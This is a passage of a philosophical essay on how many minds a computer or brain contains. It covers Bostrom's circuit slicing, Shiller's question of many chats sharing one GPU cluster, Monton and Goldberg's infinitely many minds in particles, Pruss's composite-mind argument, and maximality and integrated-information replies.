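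Whether this account favours the one-mind view is less clear than Bostrom suggests. The upper half of a copper wire would conduct a signal if someone cut it free. If that disposition is intrinsic, the half already has it before the cut. Klein also drops the requirement that a system handle every possible input, which was the reason for denying that an uncut half runs the program.

Bostrom can still reply that a computer also needs parts that block signals. A transistor has to stop the current when its gate is off, and half of its channel can't stop a signal that is getting through the other half. So half a transistor in an uncut machine doesn't work as a separate switch, even if half a wire conducts by itself.

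### A divider that no electron crosses

Finney's switchable divider shows how little basis there is for the one-mind view. No electron crosses the divider, even when it conducts. Suppose the same program runs once with the divider conducting and once with it insulating. Every electron takes the same path both times, yet on Bostrom's view there is one mind when the divider conducts and two when it insulates.

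Newstrom thought that such a circuit must already be divided, and saw no difference between dividing a circuit and finding it divided. Newstrom added that whoever set up the machine must have loaded the software twice, once on each side, because loading it once would have left the other side without it.

This reply is mistaken because electrons can cross a conducting divider. They stay on their own side only because the voltages on the two sides match. If an engineer loaded a 1 by applying 5 volts to the front edge of an empty wire, charge would spread towards the back until the whole width was at 5 volts. Loading the program once would therefore load it on both sides, and a second loading would be needed only if real insulation separated them.

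Newstrom's reasoning would also apply to any straight wire, since the current in it flows lengthwise. Every such wire would already be divided, along every lengthwise plane and not only down the middle. That is the already-many view, and it fits badly with Newstrom's earlier agreement that halving double-thick components kills nobody. If the thick machine held two people, throwing away half of every component would kill one of them. (Newstrom may have pictured a cut that keeps both halves, having described it as one that "increases the number of circuits but destroys nothing".)

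Finney also asked whether anyone inside the machine could notice the switch. Newstrom said that a processor able to sense everything would see itself losing half its memory, and accused Finney of getting the desired result by limiting what the processor could sense. But a sensor that reported the divider's state to the program would change the signals in the circuit, so the electrons would no longer take the same paths. The case therefore requires a limit on what the program can sense, and imposing it is not circular.

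### Can a mind depend on what did not happen?

The two runs differ only in what would have happened if the halves had received different signals, which they never did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it mysterious that objects can differ merely in their possible behaviour. Philosophers try to remove the mystery by finding something actual that explains the disposition. A glass vase, for example, seems to be fragile because of its irregular atomic structure, which it has whether or not anyone drops it. The divided computer likewise has an actual insulator between its halves. So the number of minds would depend on the machine's real structure rather than on events that never took place.

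We count some ordinary things in this way without finding it puzzling. Suppose a train is coasting along a straight track with no strain on its couplings, and someone undoes the middle one. Every wheel keeps turning as before, but there are now two trains, because braking the back half would no longer slow the front half.

But how we count trains is partly a matter of convenience, while the number of pains is supposed to be a fact that doesn't depend on convenience. If the program's mind is in pain, on Bostrom's view a second pain begins when the divider starts to insulate. Someone who thinks of pain as something that goes on in a system will ask what is going on now that wasn't before. The only available answer seems to be that the same activity now belongs to two systems instead of one.

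Counterfactuals also give odd results when what makes them true is outside the computer. Suppose there is no sheet, but a very fast device monitors the wires and would push sheets into all of them as soon as the two halves began to differ. The halves would compute separately if their inputs differed, so they have counterfactual independence. Switching on this device would therefore create a mind, even if the device never acted and nothing inside the computer changed. Switching on a device set to pull out existing sheets at the first difference would likewise destroy a mind.

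This is very hard to believe. An account based on the dispositions of the material inside the computer avoids the problem, because a device standing by does not affect the copper. The one-mind view is therefore more plausible if it relies on a real barrier inside the machine, but the barrier still has to turn one pain into two without blocking anything.

The already-many view doesn't have this problem. The same things happen in the front half with or without the sheet, so if they amount to a mind with the sheet, they do so without it. But nothing then determines how many minds an uncut wire contributes to, since someone can divide it in thought into two strips, three or a million. Rewiring a computer with thicker copper might also create people. The minds in neighbouring strips could never come to differ, because charge would flow between the strips and remove any difference, so it is hard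 to see what makes these minds separate.

For someone who holds the token view, the one-mind view seems more reasonable than the already-many view. Its weakness is that nobody has explained how an idle barrier adds an experience, but the already-many view implies so many minds in an ordinary wire that it is harder to accept. If the one-mind view is right, imagined cuts can't add minds beyond the limit of physical division.

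### Insulating one component at a time

When Bostrom insulates one component at a time, he first splits each gate or memory cell into two thinner ones side by side. The outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. If someone disconnects one member of a pair, the circuit still performs the same computation. A single gate is also too simple to have its own experience.

Fragments of the experience exist twice only if the insulated stretches are large enough and last long enough. Bostrom's test is whether the insulated stretch would have produced the experience on its own. The part of a program that handles vision might pass this test while the part that handles hearing still runs only once. The test also works if chance has left some parts of the divider insulating and others conducting, as long as the pattern stays fixed during the run.

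The arrangement of the insulation matters more than its amount. Suppose a glimpse of red requires a million connected gates to work for a tenth of a second, in a computer with 100 million gates. An engineer could split all 100 million gates without duplicating any experience if the halves were rejoined after each gate, but running an unbroken sheet of insulation through only the million gates that produce the red would duplicate the red.

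Finney's puzzle also arises wherever the halves rejoin. They are at the same voltage there, so removing the junction changes no electron's path. If someone removes the junctions among those million gates one at a time, a second glimpse of red appears at some point, even though the currents stay the same. Removing any single junction doesn't have to create a whole mind, but Bostrom doesn't say how large a stretch must be to produce a fragment of experience.

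The test cannot settle the dispute with the already-many view either. The front half of an uncut computer would also have produced an experience if it had existed on its own, and Bostrom's test excludes it only by requiring insulation.

### Many chats on one processor

A related problem arises on existing hardware when computations that we can describe separately share the same circuits. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers the clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs) that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These clusters often interweave the computations for many different chats.

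Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains in an online article that the processors are too expensive to reserve for one user. A processor answering one person is also working on many other people's requests, and that person's next message may go to a different server. The article compares a server to an agency of identical writers. Any of them may write the next line of your script, perhaps adding ten words to other scripts for each word added to yours. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, notes that one GPU can process dozens or hundreds of inputs at the same time.

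The calculations stay separate even though the circuits don't. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by a fixed table of weights, W. If three chats supply the lists x₁, x₂ and x₃, the GPU can set them side by side and multiply them together:

W[x₁ x₂ x₃] = [Wx₁ Wx₂ Wx₃]

Each column of the result depends on only one chat. For example, let the rows of W be (2, 1) and (0, 3). A chat that supplies (1, 2) gets (4, 6), and a chat that supplies (3, 0) gets (6, 0). If the first chat supplies (1, 1) instead, it gets (3, 3), and the second still gets (6, 0).

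The chats are therefore the reverse of two halves of an uncut wire, which contain different copper but can't carry different signals:

| | Do they have separate matter? | Would they compute separately on different inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Halves of an uncut computer | yes | no |
| Slices with a sheet between them | yes | yes |
| Chats on one GPU | only in memory | yes |

In a 2025 preprint, Shiller asks how to interpret interwoven computations that would each be conscious if run alone. Shiller draws on debates about personal identity to present two options: one GPU cluster may contain many interwoven minds, or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent, sees no clear way to choose between them, and expects this to add to the uncertainty about consciousness in commercial AI systems.

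Bostrom's reasoning favours many minds, because the chats are counterfactually independent. What Shiller calls pattern-first functionalism also favours many minds, because any collection of matter can qualify if it carries the right pattern of activity. Under system-first functionalism, only a coherent physical system can be a mind, and only if it has the organisation of one. A whole cluster might be a coherent system, but a single chat is a poor candidate, since no part of the processor is dedicated to it. This approach therefore suggests at most one mind, and perhaps none.

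In the 2026 article, Shiller uses the word "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated hardware carries out the main parts of a mind's algorithm. Human brains have a good deal of it, since a person's visual cortex handles only that person's vision, and does so for years. Ordinary computers have little, because their processors do whatever task comes next and their data moves around in memory. Shiller doesn't claim that minds need enbrainment, but points out that some theories seem to imply that they do. The philosopher Peter Unger, for example, holds that a person survives only if the physical basis of basic capacities such as reasoning and awareness continues. If minds did need dedicated hardware, dividing an ordinary laptop in thought would not produce more minds, however conscious its program seemed. A water computer with separate pipes for each part of the program would be a better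 candidate.

Several philosophers think that a chatbot should not be identified with the hardware it runs on. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, not with abstract models or hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue against identifying the mind with the hardware because one GPU serves many conversations and one conversation can move between data centres. One of their preferred candidates is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation.

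Beckmann and Butlin support this with details of how a language model uses earlier text. When Llama 3 70B has read 101 tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels of information from the first 100. These channels carry nothing from other chats on the same GPU. So the boundary between two chats, unlike an imaginary plane in a wire, is a real feature of how information flows, even though no physical barrier in the chip corresponds to it.

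The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects minds that last through a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks that only single passes through the model and its physical implementations could plausibly be conscious. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a chatbot's character could be a continuous mind even if several copies of the model help produce it. This dispute is mainly about what unifies one chat over time, whereas Shiller's is about how many minds a cluster has at once. Chalmers, like Beckmann and Butlin, is mostly concerned with states that resemble beliefs and desires, and a cluster could contain many sets of these without containing many experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also allow that it might be indeterminate whether an entity is one conscious subject or seventeen.

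If one cluster can hold many minds, the thickness of its wires doesn't limit their number. But each chat's data takes up memory, and chats that share a processor share its time. At the earlier rough figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second per mind, a cluster that performs 10¹⁸ could run 10,000 minds at full speed. It could run more minds at lower speeds, up to the limit of its memory.

Two chats could match as closely as two slices do. If two users sent the same message and the program made the same random choices for both, the GPU would do the same calculation in two columns. Bostrom's reasoning would count two minds, because each column would have changed separately if its user had written something else. An engineer might do the calculation once to save effort and send the answer to both users. There would then be only one run, and so one mind on either the token view or the type view.

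## Could infinitely many minds exist inside indivisible particles?

In *The problem of the many minds*, Monton and Goldberg argue that every working brain has infinitely many minds, all with exactly the same experiences. These minds would exist without anyone cutting the brain or imagining a line through it. The extra minds would be inside the particles, so the number of minds would be infinite even though the particles can't be divided.

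The argument has three main premises:

- A brain's properties settle which mental properties go with it.
- The universe consists of particles that have some size.
- Each particle consists of continuum-many points of "particle-stuff", and these points last through time.

Physicalists, who think that everything is physical, can accept the first assumption, and so can dualists who think that laws of nature tie nonphysical experiences to brain states. Monton and Goldberg use the vague name "particle-stuff" for whatever fills a particle because they don't want to assume that its points have any property besides position. They also assume functionalism, though they don't list it.

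"Continuum-many" means as many as there are points on a line. Georg Cantor proved that this is a larger infinity than the number of whole numbers. Given any infinite list of decimals between 0 and 1, we can write a new one that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new decimal is not on the list, so no list can include them all. We can list the pieces produced by the endless cuts in the first section (the half, the quarter, the eighth, and so on), so even those cuts would give fewer minds than Monton and Goldberg find in one brain. A longer line has no more points than a shorter one, because doubling pairs each number between 0 and 1 with one between 0 and 2 and leaves none over. Similarly, a particle of any size above zero contains continuum-many points.

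### One point from each particle

Monton and Goldberg start by imagining a world in which every particle is a single point. It has as many particles as ours, and the distance between any two of them always equals the distance between the centres of the matching particles in our world. These points have positions but no mass or charge. Monton and Goldberg reason that a brain there has a mind whenever the matching brain here does, because the points play the same causal roles as our particles, which is all that functionalism requires.

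Dots on a cinema screen could move in the right pattern without affecting one another, and a functionalist would not expect them to have a mind. The imaginary world therefore needs laws that make its points respond to one another as our particles do, not just match their motion. Such laws seem possible.

The next step is to find the same pattern of points inside a real brain. Suppose that the brain has N particles with centres at c₁, c₂, …, c_N. Choose a small displacement d, shorter than the radius of a particle, and take the point at cᵢ + d in each particle i. The distance between the chosen points in particles i and j is

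|(cᵢ + d) − (cⱼ + d)| = |cᵢ − cⱼ|,

which is the distance between the matching points in the imaginary world. The N chosen points therefore move just as the point particles do. If the point particles have a mind, Monton and Goldberg conclude, so do the chosen points.

A different displacement picks out a different point in every particle, so the two sets are disjoint. There are continuum-many displacements to choose from, and therefore continuum-many disjoint sets, each with its own mind. (Sets that share some of their points raise a separate puzzle, the Problem of the Many, and Monton and Goldberg take no position on whether those sets have separate minds.)

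Particles might spin, or the stuff inside them might flow, moving a chosen point out of place. But the point can't leave the particle, so the distance between two chosen points is never off by more than one particle diameter. For a proton-sized particle, that is less than a 200,000th of the distance between neighbouring sites on a silicon surface. Monton and Goldberg presume that the movements that produce mental states are much larger than particles, so these small errors should not matter.

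The paper is about brains, but its reasoning also applies to computers. In the capacitor from the first section, about 16 trillion electrons' worth of charge is enough to switch the transistor. If electrons have size, a set containing one point from each electron has 16 trillion points in the same places as the electrons. The set therefore represents the same 1, and it also matches the computer's changing state in every other component. So Monton and Goldberg's argument is no more of a problem for computers than for brains.

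An unrelated "many-minds" view in quantum physics also gives each brain infinitely many minds, to explain why a measurement seems to have a single result. *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015) notes that infinitely many minds on a finite number of particles and states seem to introduce an element of dualism. Monton and Goldberg avoid this problem by giving each mind its own points.

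### Can a point inside a particle cause anything?

Monton and Goldberg use Fred and Ralph's shared daydream to answer the type view. Another objection is that the parts of a mind must affect one another, and that whole particles do this but the points inside them do not.

They reply with a popular account of causation, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that particle A flies towards particle B and deflects it. If any one point in A had moved in another direction, the rest of A would have gone with it, because A is physically indivisible. A would then have missed B, and B would not have changed course. So the motion of each point in A was a cause of B's deflection.

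This test seems too generous. Suppose a fleck of paint is stuck to a billiard ball with unbreakable glue, and the ball hits a second ball. If the fleck had moved in another direction, the first ball would have gone with it and missed the second. By this test, the fleck caused the second ball to move, even if it was on the far side of the first ball and never touched the second. A defender could say that the fleck is a cause, though a minor one, but then being a cause in this sense is not much evidence of playing a part in a mind.

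The reply also creates a problem for counting the minds. It works only because all the points in a particle must move together, so the sets of points lack counterfactual independence. One set can't register a 1 while another registers a 0, because the electrons that carry the signal can't be in two places at once. Even the halves of an uncut wire are more independent than this, since they can differ for a moment before charge flows between them. If separate minds require counterfactual independence, all these sets together have only one mind.

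Giving the points more freedom would not save the argument. If a single point could break away from A, the rest of A would still hit B, so the point would fail Monton and Goldberg's test for being a cause. The sets could run independently if each point in A pushed only its partner in B, but A would then be many smaller particles travelling together instead of one indivisible particle.

Someone who takes the already-many view will deny that independence is required, and can point out that each set of points seems to satisfy Chalmers's definition of implementation. If the computer had received another input, its particles would have moved differently and carried their points with them, so each set would have followed the program's rule for that input too. The front half of an uncut wire would follow the rule only if the back half were in the same state, whereas the laws of nature guarantee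 that points in one particle would follow it. But the definition doesn't determine how many times a system implements a program, and counting parts that share no matter is a poor way to find that number. The tops and bases of chess pieces share no matter and go through the same moves, but there is only one game on the board. Sawing each piece in half would make a second game possible, because someone could then move the tops and bases separately.

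I'd count this as the main weakness of the argument.

The premises could all be true and each brain could still have only one mind, because they don't imply that points which can never separate belong to different minds.

### Empty space and the charge against functionalism

Monton and Goldberg also consider the objection that the point particles of the imaginary world have empty space around them, while the points inside a real particle are packed together. They reply that a mind evidently doesn't need much empty space. Glial cells, which hold neurons in place, fill the brain with particles that probably have no direct effect on the mind, yet nobody thinks these particles prevent the neurons from producing a mind.

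They also describe a series of brains. The first consists of N point particles, and each later brain has a few more points of particle-stuff scattered through it, until the last consists of N full-sized particles. If the original N points have a mind at the start but not at the end, they must lose it at some step, but no step seems big enough to make the difference.

As with the leaky insulator, the change could be gradual or have borderline stages. The comparison with glial cells also fails, because glial cells can move without taking the neurons' particles with them, whereas by the end of the series the added points can't move separately from the original ones. The mind may then belong to the whole particles, with the original points helping to produce it but no longer having a mind of their own.

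An anonymous referee suggested that the argument refutes functionalism by deriving an absurd result from it. The referee compared it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's theorem that every physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program. Monton and Goldberg doubt that their argument will persuade people to abandon functionalism. They say that functionalism is arguably still the dominant view, and that without a good alternative it is reasonable to keep it and treat the infinity of minds as a problem to solve, as scientists do with a theory that faces difficulties.

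*Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* raises a related objection to Chalmers, arguing that his definition of implementation allows one physical system to have two entirely different minds. Those minds would come from different computations, so counting identical runs as one would not remove them. Monton and Goldberg's minds all come from the same computation, and a functionalist can avoid them without giving up functionalism by requiring counterfactual independence when counting minds.

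### Do particles have any size?

Monton and Goldberg say that anyone who wants to reject a premise should reject the premise about size. They wrote that physics had not settled whether particles have size, and might never settle it. No accepted measurement since then has found a size for the electron.

One way to look for it is through the electron's magnetism. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and if it had smaller parts, its strength would probably differ from the value that theory predicts. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reports a measurement accurate to 0.13 parts per trillion. If δ is the gap between measurement and prediction, a common type of model gives the limit

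R < √|δ| × ħ/(mc),

where R is the electron's radius, m is its mass, and ħ/(mc) is about 3.9 × 10⁻¹³ metres. With a gap of about 0.7 parts per trillion, the radius must be below 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. In the same model, any parts inside the electron would each have to be more than a million times as heavy as the electron itself.

The limit on the electron's radius depends heavily on the model. *Towards an Improved Test of the Standard Model's Most Precise Prediction* (2019) explains that the simplest analysis would put the radius below 5 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, but only if enormous contributions to the electron's mass cancel almost perfectly. Collisions provide another limit. If electrons had parts, they would scatter as though an extra force acted between them at very short range. Experiments at LEP, a collider that smashed electrons into their antimatter counterparts, found no such force up to an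 energy scale of 10.3 trillion electronvolts. This corresponds to a radius below about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ metres, roughly 1/40,000 of a proton's radius. Navas (2024), in *Quark and Lepton Compositeness, Searches for*, still lists this limit, along with one of 8.3 trillion electronvolts for another form of the force.

These results don't prove that the electron is a point. A sphere with a radius of 10⁻³⁰ metres would also contain continuum-many points, so no nonzero upper limit on the electron's radius can refute the premise. But the premise needs positive support, and there is none for electrons.

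Protons have a measurable size, but they are not the indivisible, evenly filled particles the argument requires. CERN's *CMS looks deep inside quarks* dates the discovery that protons consist of quarks to 1968, and describes a search for parts inside quarks at scales down to 10⁻²⁰ metres. Quarks still look like points. If electrons turned out to have a size, the most likely explanation, given the history of such discoveries, would be that they too consist of smaller particles. We would then need to know whether those particles had any size.

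If electrons are points, the argument would fail for an ordinary computer, even if every other particle had a size. Each disjoint set needs its own point from every particle that matters to the computation, so the number of sets can't exceed the number of points in the particle with the fewest. Electrons carry the computer's signals, and a point electron can belong to only one set, so different sets would have to use different electrons. That is ordinary slicing, which has finite limits. In the water computer, the positions of the atomic nuclei might be enough to represent the streams. But a proton or neutron has only three main quarks, so taking one from each would give at most three disjoint sets.

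### Do the points last?

Even if particles have size, they might not contain lasting points, because an indivisible particle could fill a region without having smaller parts. Monton and Goldberg say that their picture is the natural one, and specify that each point is a material object in its own right, not just a portion of the particle's material. That picture may be natural for a grain of sand, which someone can break, but it is less obviously so for a particle that nobody could ever divide.

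They also doubt that a particle could last if its points did not. But a spot of torchlight stays on a wall for minutes while new light constantly replaces the old. If particles are more like the spot than like grains of sand, no set of points inside them lasts long enough to run a program.

### A version for fields

Quantum field theory makes that comparison more apt. A field has a value throughout space, as temperature does in a room, and on some interpretations of the theory particles are disturbances in fields rather than basic objects. Monton and Goldberg note that this would undercut their premise about particles. They suggest that a version of the problem might still arise, depending on how mental properties depend on fields, but they leave the question open.

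A functionalist can't dismiss the idea just because fields are unfamiliar material for a mind. A version for fields could use an imaginary grid of points running through a computer, say 0.01 nm apart, and the field's value at each point. If the field varies smoothly enough, these values capture nearly everything that matters to the computation. Shifting the grid along one of its axes by any distance less than 0.01 nm gives another grid that has almost the same values but shares no points with the first. There are continuum-many such shifts, so there are continuum-many disjoint grids.

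But the grids are even less independent than the points in a particle. In a typical field theory, what happens at a point depends on the field immediately around it. An influence travelling from one grid point to the next must therefore pass through points that belong to other grids, so no grid could carry out the computation by itself. Changing the values on only one grid would also disturb all the others almost at once. Quantum fields don't generally have definite values at single points, so the starting assumption is doubtful too.

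### Accepting infinitely many minds

Monton and Goldberg say one could respond to their problem by finding a fault in the logic, rejecting a premise, or accepting the conclusion. They find accepting the conclusion more interesting than rejecting a premise. You couldn't tell from your experience whether the other minds exist, since each of them would find it just as obvious that it was the only one. The conclusion therefore contradicts no observation, and Monton and Goldberg object only that it seems unbelievable.

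Later work on surplus minds, such as Segal's *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, has mostly concerned candidates that overlap almost completely, but some of it is also relevant to candidates that share no parts. Cutter's *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* treats the threat of too many conscious subjects as a reason to prefer dualism, because a dualist can suppose that the laws linking matter to experience produce only one subject per person. Such a dualist could accept all three of Monton and Goldberg's premises and still reject their conclusion, by denying that playing the right causal role is always enough for a mind.

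Cutter also considers whether extra minds would change what we ought to do. If every person contained two minds, helping two people would relieve four minds and helping one would relieve two, so it would still be better to help two. This reasoning fails if each person contains infinitely many minds, because two people would then have no more minds between them than one person has, just as a line of length 2 has no more points than a line of length 1. Under a rule of relieving the pain of as many minds as possible, there would be no reason to help two people instead of one.

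Slicing would not change the number either. A computer would have continuum-many minds before the cut, and its two halves would have continuum-many between them afterwards. Pressing the button on the water computer would leave the total unchanged, however many times anyone could press it before the atoms ran out.

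## Which overlapping parts of a computer count as minds?

The limits on slicing apply to slices that share no matter. If two minds could use some of the same parts, a computer might contain far more minds than such slices.

Suppose a computer has three gates in a row, each with a front strand (F) and a back strand (B). Three gates are far too few for a mind, but the same arithmetic applies to a large machine. Choosing one strand at each gate gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 systems: FFF, FFB, FBF, FBB, BFF, BFB, BBF and BBB. At most two can be disjoint, because each needs its own strand of the first gate. With k strands at each of N gates, there are kᴺ systems, of which at most k can be disjoint. If a system may also use both strands of a gate, the three-gate computer contains 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 systems, including the whole machine.

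Particles limit the number of strands, k, but the total number of systems is k^N, which grows exponentially with the number of gates, N. With two strands and 100 billion gates, the total is finite but has about 30 billion digits. Raising the number of strands to 65,536, the most that 15 nm slices of a 1 mm part allow, gives the total only 16 times as many digits.

The mixed systems, such as FFB, depend on the strands being joined. In an uncut computer, the front strand of one gate helps to drive both strands of the next. Insulating the junction between two gates ends this, because each strand then drives only the strand directly ahead of it:

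| Junctions insulated | Connected systems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | 8 |
| between gates 1 and 2 | FFF, FFB, BBF, BBB | 4 |
| both | FFF, BBB | 2 |

If every connected system had its own mind, slicing would destroy minds, reducing their number from kᴺ to k. Anyone who holds the already-many view, that an uncut computer contains many minds, has to accept this or explain why the mixed systems don't have minds.

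### Pruss's third mind

Pruss argues that functionalism miscounts even two plainly separate minds. Suppose the universe contains one conscious machine, A, and someone makes a duplicate, A*, so far away that neither affects the other. Surely there are now two minds. Pruss treats a mind as a network of boxes, each with a set of states and rules for responding to inputs. For a functionalist, any system whose boxes, states and connections match those of a mind one for one is also a mind, whatever is inside the boxes.

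Each box in the composite system A** is a pair made up of a box in A and the matching box in A*. When both members of a pair are in state s, the pair is in state s**. If they are in different states, the pair is "broken", and a system with a broken box counts as dead. A and A* always match, so no pair breaks, and the pairs follow the same rules as the boxes of A. Functionalism therefore implies that A** is a mind. It is a different object from A and from A*, so there are three minds. A functionalist could deny that anything inside a larger mind is itself a mind, but that would rule out both A and A* and leave only A**. Pruss concludes that functionalism gives three minds or one, but not two.

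A natural objection is that two distant machines are not a single system. Pruss replies by tying their matching inputs together, so that they always carry the same value, and doing the same with their outputs. A** then has one set of inputs and one set of outputs. But if someone tied your eyes and muscles to those of a person who already saw and did exactly what you do, there would still be two people, not three. A box doesn't have to be in one place either, since its state may be spread over several memory chips when software emulates a processor.

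Another objection is that the "broken" state is artificial, since both machines would keep working if they differed. Pruss therefore adds a watcher, Black, who will blow up both machines at the first difference. The composite now has a real broken state, though Black never has to act. It is hard to believe that watching two machines with a plan to destroy them creates another mind. If a crowd watched instead, with one person for each pair of boxes, it would also be strange if the extra mind vanished when somebody fell asleep. Black is also a problem for anyone who counts minds by counterfactual independence, because A and A* would now be destroyed if they ran on different inputs. As with the standby device that would push sheets into a computer, the sensible response is to look only at the material inside the machines.

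A functionalist might instead say that a system is not a mind if it contains smaller minds. Pruss answers by imagining a homunculus, a tiny conscious person who replaces one simple box in your brain and does its job reliably while exploring the brain out of curiosity. You would presumably still have a mind, with another mind inside it. But the homunculus has its own thoughts, whereas A and A* each run the same program as A**. A functionalist can accept minds inside minds and still deny that a system is a further mind when a smaller part of it runs the same program. That rule gives two minds for A and A*, but eight for the uncut computer with three gates.

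Pruss's argument also requires the boxes to be deterministic. If two boxes each made ten random choices between two equally likely states, they would make the same ten choices only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Pruss notes that a functionalist could avoid the argument's conclusion by insisting that every conscious material mind contains some randomness, but that is a strong claim with little to support it.

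By the same reasoning, two clocks on a wall that agree would make up a third clock. We can say that the pair is at three o'clock when both clocks show three, and broken when they differ. The pair then follows the same rules as each clock, but nobody would say there are three clocks on the wall, or give up the idea that a clock is whatever keeps time in the right way. We would say that the definition doesn't include a rule for counting clocks. Functionalism and Chalmers's definition of implementation also lack a counting rule, but Pruss hasn't shown that functionalism is false.

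### Slicing the solder joints

Pruss also reaches the third mind by gradually altering a single electronic mind. An engineer adds a duplicate chip to every box, with diodes to stop the two chips from interfering, and then doubles every wire. One chip and one wire in each pair are red, and the others are blue. The red and blue parts meet at blobs of solder. The engineer slices through each blob so that red stays connected to red and blue to blue. Only the connections to the outside world remain joined.

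No single step seems to stop the whole machine from being a mind. But at the end, the red parts and the blue parts are each a complete copy of the original. If the whole is still a mind, there are now three minds. If there are only two, then one mind became two after the engineer had sliced some number of joints, and Pruss thinks that any choice of number would be arbitrary.

Pruss considers the reply that the number of minds is vague partway through the slicing, just as it may be vague where minds begin in a series of organisms from flowers to humans. He rejects it because the extra mind would either be thinking about general relativity in full or not thinking at all. But the number of thinkers can be vague even when the thought is clear. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a spatially scattered mind that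 is neither determinately one subject nor determinately many. Bostrom's fractions would also allow the quantity of an experience to rise from one to two while its quality stays the same. So the sliced joints are a problem for anyone who wants an exact number at every stage, but not for functionalists in general.

### Clouds, brains and wires

A computer contains overlapping candidates even if nobody doubles its parts, because its edges are fuzzy. Peter Unger calls this the Problem of the Many. For example, a cloud's droplets gradually thin out towards its edge, so it is doubtful whether some of them belong to it. Swapping one doubtful droplet for another gives a slightly different collection that is just as good a candidate for being the cloud. If 100 droplets are equally doubtful and each candidate includes exactly 50 of them, there are about 10²⁹ candidates. Either all of them are clouds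 or it is hard to see why any one of them is.

Unger, in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, applies this to brains, which also have particles at their edges that may or may not belong to them. If each candidate brain produces its own subject, billions of people are now sitting in your chair reading this sentence. Unger finds this much more disturbing than having billions of overlapping digestive systems. It matters little whether we say that one system or billions digest a piece of chocolate, but it seems incredible that billions of people are tasting it. Like Cutter, Unger takes this as evidence that people are not wholly physical, since one nonphysical self could interact with all the candidate brains.

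Segal argues that anyone who thinks people are material objects must accept that there are many conscious subjects where we would normally count one person. Any collection of particles that makes up a conscious person overlaps with others that differ from it by only a few particles. Such a small difference shouldn't remove consciousness, so those collections are conscious too.

One popular solution for clouds and trees is that the words are vague. The word "tree" can be made precise in many ways, each of which picks out exactly one of the candidates, so it is true that there is one tree even though no particular candidate is definitely it. Segal doubts that this works for "conscious", because either there is something it is like to be a thing or there isn't, and even faint experience is experience. This reply is weaker against someone who already accepts indeterminate or fractional minds.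 Segal also assumes that whether something is conscious doesn't depend on its surroundings, which some physicalists reject.

The extra subjects would matter for ethics because bigger bodies have more of them. If each of n doubtful atoms can be in or out, there are 2ⁿ candidates, so ten more doubtful atoms multiply the number by 1,024. Cutter takes from the philosopher Jonathan Simon the rule that we should relieve as many subjects as possible. Under this rule, we would have to help a large person before a small one in equal pain, and a program on a machine with thick wires before the same program on a machine with thin ones.

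### Rules that pick one winner

Another way to reduce the number is to say that parts of a conscious thing don't count as additional minds. In *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, Sider (2003) calls a property maximal if large parts of a thing with the property do not have it themselves. Being a house is maximal, since a house minus one window is not a second house. Sider thinks being conscious is maximal too.

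Sider takes his example from the philosopher Trenton Merricks. Mary has lost a finger. Martha is just like Mary but has all her fingers, so all of Martha except that finger, "Martha-minus", is an atom-for-atom duplicate of Mary. Mary is conscious, but Martha-minus presumably isn't, or there would be two conscious beings in Martha's chair. Merricks infers that the properties and arrangement of a thing's atoms don't settle whether it is conscious. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, he gives a version in which the part is a person minus one atom. Sider replies that consciousness also depends on what a thing is attached to. On his view, Martha-minus isn't conscious only because it is part of a larger conscious thing. He calls what Mary and Martha-minus share "consciousness*".

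Maximality works well for doubtful atoms but less well for slices. One strand out of 1,000 is not a large part of a computer, so the rule as stated doesn't exclude it. We could extend the rule so that no part of a mind counts as another mind, but then Pruss's homunculus would stop counting as a mind when it started working in your brain. Limiting the extended rule to parts that run the same program would avoid this. But A and A* are both parts of A**, so if A** is conscious*, the limited rule would exclude them both and leave one mind instead of two. If we don't extend the rule, and half of a system is too small to count as a large part, all three count as minds. So even with Maximality, we need a reason to deny that A** is a single system.

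Cutter objects on ethical grounds and calls the maximality reply a "wretched subterfuge". If Martha is in agony, Martha-minus is internally just like someone in agony, and would take little comfort in learning that the word "agony" doesn't apply to parts. Sider answers that a multitude of conscious* things is harmless because they share nearly all their matter and think all the same thoughts. That seems reasonable for a person with or without a finger, but it is less reassuring for strands. Two randomly chosen systems share about half their matter in a machine with two strands, and about a thousandth in a machine with 1,000.

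Integrated information theory measures consciousness by causal integration (Φ). Under its exclusion rule, which Tononi and Koch (2014) list among the theory's basic postulates in *Consciousness*, only the system with the most Φ in a set of overlapping systems is conscious. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a brain could also contain separate minor systems with a minimal consciousness of their own.

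Exclusion gives the right answer for Pruss's duplicates. Nothing passes between A and A*, so the pair has no Φ as a whole, but each machine may have a high Φ, in which case there are two minds. The rule also gives an exact answer about the solder joints. Suppose the joined machine has a Φ of 10, each half would have 6.5 on its own, and every sliced joint takes 1 from the whole. After three slices the whole still has the higher Φ, at 7, but the fourth slice reduces it to 6, so two minds replace one. The point at which the number changes is no longer arbitrary, but Bostrom found this kind of sudden change implausible in computers with unreliable gates.

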